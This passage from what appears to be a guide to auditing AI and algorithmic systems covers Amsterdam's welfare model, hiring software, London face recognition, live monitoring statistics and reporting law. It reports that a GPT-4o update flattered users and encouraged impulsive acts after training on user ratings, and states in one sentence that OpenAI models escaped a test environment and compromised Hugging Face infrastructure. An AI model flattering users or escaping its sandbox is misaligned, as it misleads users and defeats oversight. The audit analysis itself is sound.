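*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of side effect in 3,000 datasets. When a small group truly had a higher prevalence, reweighting raised its rate of missed cases by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from doing worse on that group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so someone looking only at accuracy would have missed the harm. In welfare checks a missed case spares someone an investigation, so the harm would fall on different people, but equal rates can still conceal that the equality came from doing worse on one group.

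In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the old process but was not noticeably better at finding cases worth investigating. In late November the city stopped the project, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

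The city could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications, because the model had replaced them in flagging applications. The Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed the same applications, but according to the register, enforcement staff saw them only after the model had flagged them. Such a review checks the model's output but does not show whom a caseworker would have flagged independently. The city therefore had to compare the pilot with earlier results from the old process. It rejected the model and returned to the old process, which was biased in the same direction.

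### Why the bias may have reversed

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for a population in which far fewer people needed investigating than in the training data. That probably explains the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction. The city could test whether the threshold contributed to the reversal, and it wouldn't need any new investigations to do so. The pilot already flagged and checked everyone who would be above a higher threshold, so the city can recalculate the gap at 0.6, 0.7 and so on. If Dutch applicants are worse off at every threshold, a higher one would not have removed the bias.

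The drop in prevalence doesn't explain the reversal either, and may make it more puzzling. The published percentages for the first model imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch people in that data were worth investigating. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in such data, its false positive rates (the share of people not worth investigating whom it flagged) would be about 37% for non-Dutch people and 28% for Dutch people. If those rates held and only 7% of live applicants in each group were worth investigating, the model would wrongly flag 35% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, so the false positive rates must have changed, unless the result was due to chance or to different prevalence in the two groups.

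A change in the applicant mix could have caused this. The city had investigated all the innocent people in the training data, so many of them probably looked suspicious. The pilot covered all incoming applications, most of them unremarkable. If innocent non-Dutch people in the old cases looked more suspicious than ordinary non-Dutch applicants, a correction based on the old cases would be too large. The city could check this by reweighting its earlier results to match the pilot applicants' characteristics. If the reweighted results showed a higher false positive share for Dutch applicants, the mix would be a good explanation. The totals the city gave to Lighthouse Reports cover only one demographic attribute at a time, so they are not detailed enough for this test.

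Subjective labels could also have produced the reversal without any change in the model's behaviour. The city admitted that its staff could interpret "investigation worthy" differently. If investigators in the pilot were quicker to clear Dutch applicants, more of the flags on those applicants would count as wrong. The caseworkers' earlier errors fit this pattern, but the investigators' check of the first model does not. Two investigators could settle this by independently labelling the same files with names and nationalities removed.

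To judge whether the reversal could be due to chance, an auditor needs numbers of people as well as percentages. The smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages for the first model, allowing for rounding, are these:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People | 876 | 345 |
| Not worth investigating | 464 | 139 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 61 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
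| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The gap on the city's chosen measure is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 8.6. The 30% difference that led the city to reweight its data could therefore be due to chance. If the actual counts were twice as large, which would fit the percentages equally well, the interval would just exclude zero. The gap in false positive rates is much clearer, at 18 points with an interval from 9 to 27.

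The 22% gap between women and men in the pilot was reported without a margin of error. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The gap would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged roughly a fifth or more of all applicants. That is possible, since the prevalence calculation above gives a share of more than a quarter.

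For nationality, the test and pilot results are both uncertain. If the pilot had the same proportion of Dutch people as the table and a fifth of applicants were wrongly flagged, a gap of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. To show that the gap had changed since the test, in which the groups came out almost equal, the pilot gap would have to exceed about 6 points. Lighthouse Reports calls the Dutch false positive share "substantially higher", which is not precise enough to settle the question. It has published the group totals with its code, and anyone citing the reversal as proof that debiasing fails should first run this calculation on them.

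Amsterdam had good reason to stop even if the reversal was due to chance, because Smart Check led to more investigations without finding errors noticeably more often. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. People who face home visits can reasonably expect the city to have stronger evidence than that.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

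Developers of general-purpose models can run randomised trials, usually called A/B tests, on a small share of their users. OpenAI did this before updating GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The users who tried the new version liked it, and the results of offline tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, looked good. But after the release, the model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

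OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The A/B test relied on similar evidence (ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage), so to some extent it measured what the training had optimised.

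The trial did not measure how often someone other than the flattered user would judge a reply sycophantic, and OpenAI's release process had no test for this. OpenAI could have given a random sample of conversations from both arms of the trial to a grader with instructions for recognising sycophancy and compared the rates. A larger trial without that measurement would only have shown more precisely how much users liked the model. OpenAI also admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback, so a longer trial might have helped if it had measured how people were doing after several weeks.

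Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called that the wrong decision. The testers' unease was a good reason to wait while someone worked out what felt wrong and how to measure it, though such unease shouldn't always stop a release.

The speed of the release made the mistake worse. OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday, reached every user by Friday, and only then spent the weekend monitoring the results. It changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about another day. A staged release protects people only if it pauses long enough for someone to examine the results before the next increase.

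After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give detailed feedback. These volunteers may notice problems that don't show up in ratings, but they are probably more experienced and sceptical than most users, so the failure rates they encounter may not apply to everyone else.

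For GPT-5, released later that year, OpenAI took the measurement that was missing in April. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from the *GPT-5 System Card*. On a fixed set of messages, the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a reduction of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The offline test therefore predicted the live improvement fairly well, though a relative fall doesn't show how common sycophancy remained.

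*GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the reduction a large short-term improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler form that people don't notice. A grader could also miss the subtler form.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* forecasts live failure rates, but these forecasts still need checking in a trial.

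### How large a pilot needs to be

An auditor can work out the size of a pilot as follows:

1. Choose the error that matters, the two groups to compare, and the smallest gap that would change the decision to release.
2. Take the expected error rate from a silent run, because the training data may have a very different prevalence.
3. Calculate how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting that gap.
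4. Convert this into a total number of cases and a length of time, allowing for repeat applicants and missing ground truth. If one group is small, either run the pilot for longer or select more of its members.
5. Write down what the organisation will do if the gap is too large, if it is clearly small enough, and if the interval is too wide to tell.

Suppose Amsterdam expected to wrongly flag 10% of men and wanted to detect a 22% higher share among women, which is 12.2%. With the formula for comparing two groups, each group needs:

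7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.122 × 0.878) / 0.022² ≈ 3,200 people

If half of applicants are women, the pilot needs 6,400 applications to detect such a gap reliably. It had 1,600, which gave the city less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. At about 1,600 applications every three months, reaching 6,400 would take a year. De Koning had wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model.

To find out whether the model's gap is larger than the caseworkers', the city would need about four times as many applications again, split at random between the two processes. The comparison adds uncertainty because the city would have to measure both gaps.

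A pilot of 6,400 would also wrongly flag about 710 people, each of whom might face questions about their bank account or a delay in payments. A silent run of the same size would produce as many wrong flags, but investigators could check them without consequences for the applicants. The city could then run a much smaller pilot to find out how often staff accept a wrong flag and how long applicants wait for someone to correct it.

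## Auditing the system while it runs

A pilot tests a system on a few thousand cases. In full use the system may handle that many in a day, and nobody checks most of its outputs. The auditor has to choose which outputs to check, and that choice determines what the audit can show.

### Choosing live cases to review

In a random sample, every case is equally likely to be checked, so the sample's error rate estimates the rate for all cases. But the sample may include very few people from a small group. Suppose a welfare office's system makes 100,000 decisions a month, 2,000 of them about people in one small group. A random sample of 1,000 decisions will contain about 20 from that group. If three of those are wrong, the group's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

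The office could instead check 500 decisions about the small group and 500 about everyone else. If reviewers find 75 errors in the small group (15%) and 25 among the rest (5%), the interval for the small group narrows to between 12% and 18%. The overall rate now needs a correction, because half the sample comes from 2% of the cases. Simply adding up the errors would give 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The auditor should weight each checked case by the number of live cases it represents, which is 2,000 / 500 = 4 for the small group and 98,000 / 500 = 196 for everyone else:

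75 × 4 + 25 × 196 = 5,200 errors in 100,000 decisions, or 5.2%

The overall figure is slightly less precise than one from a random sample, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.4. The same method works for checking flagged and unflagged cases separately. The auditor should record each case's chance of selection when drawing the sample, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

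Complaints can reveal failures that a sample misses. In February 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after street cameras with live face recognition wrongly matched him to someone on a police watchlist. According to the judgment in his later court case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the person on the watchlist was his brother. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. His case suggests that the system may confuse close relatives, though it can't show how often that happens. An auditor could test for this error with volunteers.

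Auditors can't calculate error rates from complaints because people differ in how readily they complain. If a system makes 100 errors in one group and 400 in another, but 10% of the first group's errors lead to a complaint and only 1% of the second's, the first group will file 10 complaints and the second will file 4. Some people also lack the evidence to complain. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that the cameras led police to stop 925 people in 2025 without taking further action. Garbett, a London Assembly member who wants police to stop using the technology, asked whether such people could have a record of the stop. The mayor replied that police don't have to make one.

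### Ground truth that comes late or never

Errors often come to light slowly. The welfare office may know of 50 wrong decisions from January six months later, but only 20 from June one month later. If only a quarter of January's errors had come to light within a month, the June figure points to about 20 / 0.25 = 80 errors, so errors may have risen even though the known count is lower. The auditor should compare the number of errors known the same length of time after each month. This works only if appeals still take about as long as they used to.

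Auditors sometimes never get the ground truth. When a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the police system immediately deletes the biometric data and blurs the face in the pictures officers see, as Holgate and Farbey describe. This protects the people scanned, but police can't later count the wanted people the system missed. They could estimate that number by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. In an earlier street test, volunteers did this about 4,000 times, according to Biometric Update.

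### Missing group data

The deletion also means police don't know the ethnicity of the people they scan. Hyphen (2024) reported that when the campaign group StopWatch asked for a breakdown by ethnicity of the people officers engaged with, the Metropolitan Police could not provide one.

An auditor without group data might infer it, for instance from names, but this can make the gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. For example, suppose a system is wrong about 15% of the 200 people in group B and 5% of the 800 people in group A. Software that guesses the group from names correctly places 140 of the 200 people in group B, but also puts 80 people from group A there.

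| | True groups | Inferred groups, if names have no effect on errors | Inferred groups, if the system reacts to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in group B | 15% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Error rate in group A | 5% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 5.6 | 14.3 |

In the middle column, mixing the groups hides almost half the gap. In the last column, the system makes more errors about people whose names sound typical of group B. It makes errors about 28 of the 140 people in group B whom the software recognises and 12 of the 80 it wrongly adds to that group. The true error rates are the same as before, but the gap between the inferred groups is larger than the true gap.

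It is better to ask a random sample of people which group they belong to, and to keep the answers from anyone who decides their cases. Some people won't answer, but the auditor can still check the decisions about them and compare the overall error rate in those decisions with the rate for people who did answer. A large difference means the error rates calculated for each group may be misleading. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because opposite differences in two groups can cancel out.

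### Hiring software that passed in aggregate

Findings also depend on the unit of analysis, meaning whether the auditor counts or compares applications, people, jobs or months. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied live decisions by pymetrics, a company whose software uses online games to assess job applicants on traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. A model for each job then recommends the applicant or not, and employers usually reject those it doesn't recommend. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

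Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of those from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, after a correction meant to keep chance results to at most 5% of the findings. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. These positions attracted many applicants and received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

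If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications, or about 29% of them.

The total can hide this. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs, and the software recommends 60 of the white applicants for each. It recommends 36 Black applicants for the first job, an impact ratio of 0.6, and 66 for the second. Across both jobs, it recommends 51% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones, a ratio of 0.85, which passes even though the higher rate for the second job doesn't help Black people who applied only for the first.

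Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. If the acceptance rate for every group is 80% in one job and 20% in another, a group whose members mostly apply for the second will have a much lower overall rate. Testing each job separately avoids both mistakes, and US guidelines already judge employers this way. But the official example for New York City's hiring audit law appears to merge data across jobs and employers.

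The finding is consistent with the vendor's earlier audits. Researchers at pymetrics had pooled all applications and found no group below 0.8, and the new totals agree with theirs. In another study, which pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. But that constraint applies to the people the developer used to build and check the model, and job applicants may play the games differently. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they couldn't test this explanation.

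Race was unknown for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about it. As a result, more than half of the 1,746 positions have no finding for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the adverse impact, and they are probably right about the number of people and jobs affected. But the 10.6% could be too high or too low, because the positions with enough data may differ from the others.

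The study also can't give an error rate. It counts rejections, but nobody knows which were wrong because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate a model, but an employer may be able to justify that impact.

An auditor who looks at each job separately would miss how often the same person is rejected from every job they apply for. Among people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. If each model had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people with ten applications, 4% were rejected every time, compared with almost nobody if the decisions had been independent. One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days, so an unlucky session can count against them many times.

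### The final outcome and the stages before it

A hiring process can also look unfair at intermediate stages even when its final outcome looks fair. *Applied and Filtered* examines Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where staff use the search platform TalentClue to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

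Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

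There was no significant difference for salaries below €15,000. An audit of hiring totals would therefore have missed that women were less likely to be shortlisted for full-time and better-paid work. Even within the same sector, staff usually matched women to lower-paid vacancies than they did men.

The even result at the end is also weak evidence. The agency doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it sends an employer a shortlist, and only about 0.5% of the pairings for Spanish candidates got that far. The shortlist results rest on far more data, but one person can appear in many pairings, so the significance tests probably make those results look more certain than they are. According to the audit, gender is missing from 24% of the records, yet its counts of men and women, more than 240,000 entries each, would cover nearly all of them. This discrepancy should be resolved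 before anyone relies on small differences.

The audit also can't show what caused the gaps. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record which filters or keywords they use, or whom a search leaves out. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appear in the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records. If the agency saved each search and the candidates it excluded, the next auditor could distinguish the platform's effect from the staff's.

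### Ten false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police used live face recognition 203 times between September 2024 and September 2025, which led to 2,077 alerts, as Jacques (2025) reports in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. Police arrested 962 people. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned. Officers spoke to six of those ten people for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four.

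The force publishes a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is 10 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This is the risk to a passer-by, about 1 in 300,000 each time they pass the cameras. Someone who passed them 250 times in a year would have a risk of about 1 in 1,200, if each pass were independent. Most people's risk is probably lower, but it is higher for people who resemble someone on the watchlist.

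For an officer who receives an alert, the relevant rate is the share of alerts that were false, which was 10 of 2,077 (about 0.5%, or 1 in 208). Both rates are accurate only if police recognised every false alert. Police judged some alerts false without stopping anyone, so they may also have accepted some wrong matches without stopping anyone.

Eight of the ten people were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force called this a very small sample and said any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the share of scanned faces that belonged to Black people, which nobody recorded. The table shows the result for three possible shares.

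| Share of scanned faces that were Black | Chance of at least 8 in 10, if the risk per face is equal | False alert rate for Black people, compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04% | 12 times as high |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times as high |
| 60% | 17% | 2.7 times as high |

The first chance is 45 × 0.25⁸ × 0.75² for exactly eight, plus small amounts for nine and ten. At 25%, the result would happen by chance about once in 2,400 years like this one. At 60%, it would not be unusual, though ten alerts would be too few to show that the risks were equal. The share would have to be about half for a result this uneven to happen by chance one time in 20.

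Some evidence suggests the share was lower than that. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) summarises Garbett's earlier research, which found that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with an above-average Black population, including parts of Croydon (40%), Haringey (36%) and Lewisham (34%). If those areas were also typical of the following year, and the people walking past resembled the residents, the ten alerts would be hard to explain by chance alone. But crowds outside stations and shopping centres can differ a lot from the people who live nearby.

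Even a significant result wouldn't prove that the algorithm is worse at recognising Black faces. False matches tend to be with people who look similar, so a watchlist with many Black people on it could produce the same pattern. The person stopped by mistake is no better off either way, but police could change the threshold or the software if the algorithm were at fault. If the watchlist were the cause, they would have to look at who is on it.

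The force could answer the first question cheaply by having an observer count how many people of each apparent ethnicity walk past at random times during each deployment, keeping only the totals. The observer will misjudge some people, but counting 20 people at each of 100 deployments would be enough to tell a share of 25% from one of 60%. The force should also publish the watchlist's totals by ethnicity.

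More alerts would also help, but they come slowly. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for 2025, a period that overlaps with the first. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex police paused their cameras after a study found them "significantly more likely" to identify Black people.

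### Monitoring that allows for constant checking

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should continuously estimate the risk that a system breaks a stated limit. An auditor who repeats an ordinary significance test every week on all the data so far has about a 30% chance of finding a change within a year, even if nothing has changed.

The betting method from the section on test groups solves this problem too. Suppose the welfare office has set a limit of 5% wrong decisions and checks 50 random decisions a week. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and bets that the true rate is 10%. Each wrong decision multiplies the score by 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, and each right one by 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947. As before, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the system stays within the limit, so the stopping rule is to raise the alarm when it does. Here is how it might go:

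| Week | Wrong decisions out of 50 | Score at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 39 |

The alarm comes in week 5, after 23 wrong decisions in 250 (9.2%). No single week looked alarming, but the score accumulated the evidence.

The size of the bet matters. If the true rate is 10%, the score takes about 150 cases on average to reach 20. If the rate is 7%, this bet will tend to lose, even though the system is over the limit. A bet on 7% would then reach 20 after about 800 cases. An auditor who doesn't know which rate to expect can put half the initial stake on each and add the two scores, and the 5% guarantee still holds.

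A long period without problems can make the method slow to detect a new one. After a year at an error rate of exactly 5%, the score will typically be so close to zero that, if the rate then doubled, the alarm would take another 45 weeks. The auditor can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 every three months. The score then has four chances a year to reach 20 by luck, so the threshold should rise to 80 to keep the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5%. If the error rate doubled just after a reset, detecting the change would take about 210 cases, or a little over four weeks.

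The guarantee also requires that the cases come from a random sample. Complaints must stay out of the score because nearly all of them would count as errors. Late ground truth can bias the score in the same way if mistakes come to light sooner than correct decisions, so the auditor should wait until every case in the week's sample has an answer before updating the score. For a small group, the office can keep a separate score and check more of that group's cases.

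### A changed population or a changed system

An alarm shows that errors have become more common, but not why. If the office has kept its old cases and the old version of the system, it can run both versions on both sets of cases. The error rates might be:

| | Cases from January | Cases from June |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 5% | 7% |
| June version | 6% | 8% |

The error rate has risen from 5% to 8%. Two percentage points of the rise come from the cases, because both versions do worse on those from June, and the third comes from the system, because the new version does worse than the old one on the same cases. The office should also ask the June reviewers to recheck some January cases without seeing the original verdicts. If they find more errors than the first reviewers did, part of the rise comes from stricter reviewing.

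If a supplier won't provide old versions, the customer can still submit the same set of cases every month. Any change in the outputs must then come from the system or its settings, or from random variation if the system doesn't always give the same answer. With a language model, the customer needs to run each case several times to distinguish random variation from a change in the system or its settings.

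This doesn't work when staff are part of the system, because nobody can rerun the decisions they made five years ago. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would shrink the gap. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio between their rates rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. If it had stayed at 0.69, the gap in 2022 would have been more than 3 points, so the lower overall rate only partly explains the smaller gap.

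The rest of the narrowing may reflect a rise in part-time vacancies rather than better treatment of women by staff, since women did worst in full-time vacancies and slightly better than men in part-time ones. The auditors could check this by reweighting the 2022 vacancies to match the 2017 mix of full-time and part-time jobs.

The London figures are open to similar doubt. South East Londoner reports that the false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The first figure comes from only three deployments, according to Garbett, and the software may well have improved since. But police have also put more people on their watchlists. If more of the people walking past are on a watchlist, there are more correct alerts, so a smaller share of alerts are false even if the software hasn't changed.

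### When outputs shape later data

A system can also influence the data that auditors use to check it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 welfare claims, 50 of them fraudulent. A model wrongly rates the first district as riskier, so the office investigates 800 claims there and 200 in the second. If it picks claims at random within each district, it will find about 40 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. The records now make it look as if the first district has four times as much fraud. A new model trained on these records will lead the office to send even more investigators there.

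Dividing by the number of investigations instead of claims reveals the mistake, because 40 / 800 and 10 / 200 are both 5%. This correction is valid only because the investigations were random within each district. If the model also selected the individual claims, the auditor would again have selective labels, and the office would know almost nothing about fraud among people the model rates as low-risk.

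Hiring software can create a similar loop. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of people to recommend. If an employer has hired only people an earlier model recommended, those examples will increasingly be people who play the games in ways that model scored highly. Good workers it rejected never join the staff, so the next model can't learn from them, and a test on current staff won't reveal the error.

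Police say they have avoided one such loop. The Metropolitan Police mostly sends its cameras to places with high or rising crime. If arrests from the cameras raised a district's crime figures, each deployment would help justify the next. Police told Garbett that these arrests don't count towards the crime rate they use, though Garbett was still waiting for written confirmation.

Conversely, a successful system can make its correct outputs look wrong. If an alarm warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents the deterioration, the record will show an alarm and a patient who stayed well. An auditor would count that as a false positive, so the system will seem less accurate as nurses get better at responding to its alarms.

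The most reliable way to break these loops is to decide a small number of cases at random. An average position in the pymetrics data had 2,404 applications, of which the software would reject about 1,000. An employer could pass a random 2% of the rejected applicants, about 20 people, to recruiters without telling them whom the software had rejected. Across fifty similar positions, recruiters would consider 1,000 of these applicants on their merits. Some would be hired, and the employer could see how well they did the job.

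Random checks are harder to justify when they burden people, as a fraud investigation does, so the office should do few of them and make each as light as possible. Withholding an alarm from a random group of patients would usually be unacceptable once a hospital believes the alarm works. Doctors can instead review a random sample of alarms, without knowing what happened next, and judge from the patient's condition at the time whether each alarm was justified.

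## Reporting errors to regulators, operators and the people affected

The results of a live audit are useful to people outside the organisation that ran it. The developer may be able to fix the system, other organisations may be using the same one, and the people affected by its errors may not know about them. The law requires some reporting before release, during use and after something goes wrong. The table shows whether three sets of rules require results for the live population.

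| | Before release | During use | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but test data must represent the people the system is for | Yes, but the Act doesn't prescribe error rates by group | Individual serious incidents, not rates |
| US medical devices | No, test results usually suffice | Usually no | Individual deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, not rates |
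| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, unless there is too little live data | Yes, every year, with the same exception | No reporting duty |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and medical devices. Before release, the developer must document how it tested the system and how accurate the system is, overall and for the groups it will be used on. The test data must be sufficiently representative of those groups and suit the setting. The Act does not require anyone to test the system on live cases before release.

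The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the developer to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release. This means collecting live data, but the developer has a lot of freedom in choosing which. Sensitive operational data held by police are exempt, so the maker of a face search system might never learn how its matches turned out. The Commission must publish guidance with a template monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, and could use it to ask for results for each group.

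Most developers don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It kept the 2 August 2026 start date for monitoring and incident reporting, but these duties probably apply to few systems before December 2027, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system.

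Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling the same model. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore use hiring software already on the market in November 2027 for years without these duties applying. The exemption also gives the supplier a reason not to fix a failure mode if the fix would count as a significant design change.

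A serious incident directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the developer at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries.

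Discrimination can count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting to significant interference with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A single wrongful stop would probably not qualify, but a pattern of them would. A developer can report such a pattern only if someone has measured errors by group.

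Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI told the European regulator about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

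### US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration usually relies on test results to decide whether a medical device can be sold. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI devices report results for relevant groups and describe how they will monitor performance. The agency can order a study of a device in use or make monitoring a condition of approval. Manufacturers have to investigate complaints, but they generally don't have to measure error rates in use unless the agency requires it.

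A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the regulator and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

These rules work better for a pump that breaks than for software that is expected to be wrong some of the time. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. If a manufacturer states that its detector misses 5% of fractures, the manufacturer can argue that any one miss is within specification. If the detector then misses 100 of 1,000 fractures in a year instead of the expected 50, each miss still looks like one the manufacturer allowed for, and the problem is visible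 only in the miss rate.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closest to requiring live results. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

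The city's rules on data are:

- The audit must use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool.
- An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it gave the auditor its own data too, or has never used the tool.
- An employer may rely on test data if "insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". The published summary must then explain why the auditor didn't use historical data, and how the test data were generated and obtained.

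The exception for test data is vague. It applies statistical significance to an audit, though the term describes a difference between groups, and the rule sets no minimum number of applicants. Whether 500 applicants are enough depends on how small a difference the auditor needs to detect.

Letting employers pool data is a bigger weakness. An employer that contributes 500 applications to a pool of a million meets the requirement, but the result would be almost the same however the tool treated that employer's applicants. The pymetrics software, for instance, passed when all applications were analyzed together but not in every job. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require employers to find out whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well.

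Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that about 5% had posted one. The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tool has too little influence on decisions to be covered, but an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

According to *Applied and Filtered*, the same study found that 96% of posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. But about 20 employers (5% of 391) posted audits, and no whole number out of about 20 gives 96%, so the figure probably counts individual ratios or several audits per employer. It also probably makes the tools look better than they are, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, rather than post the audit. A later analysis of 116 public audits, also cited there,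 described them as "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

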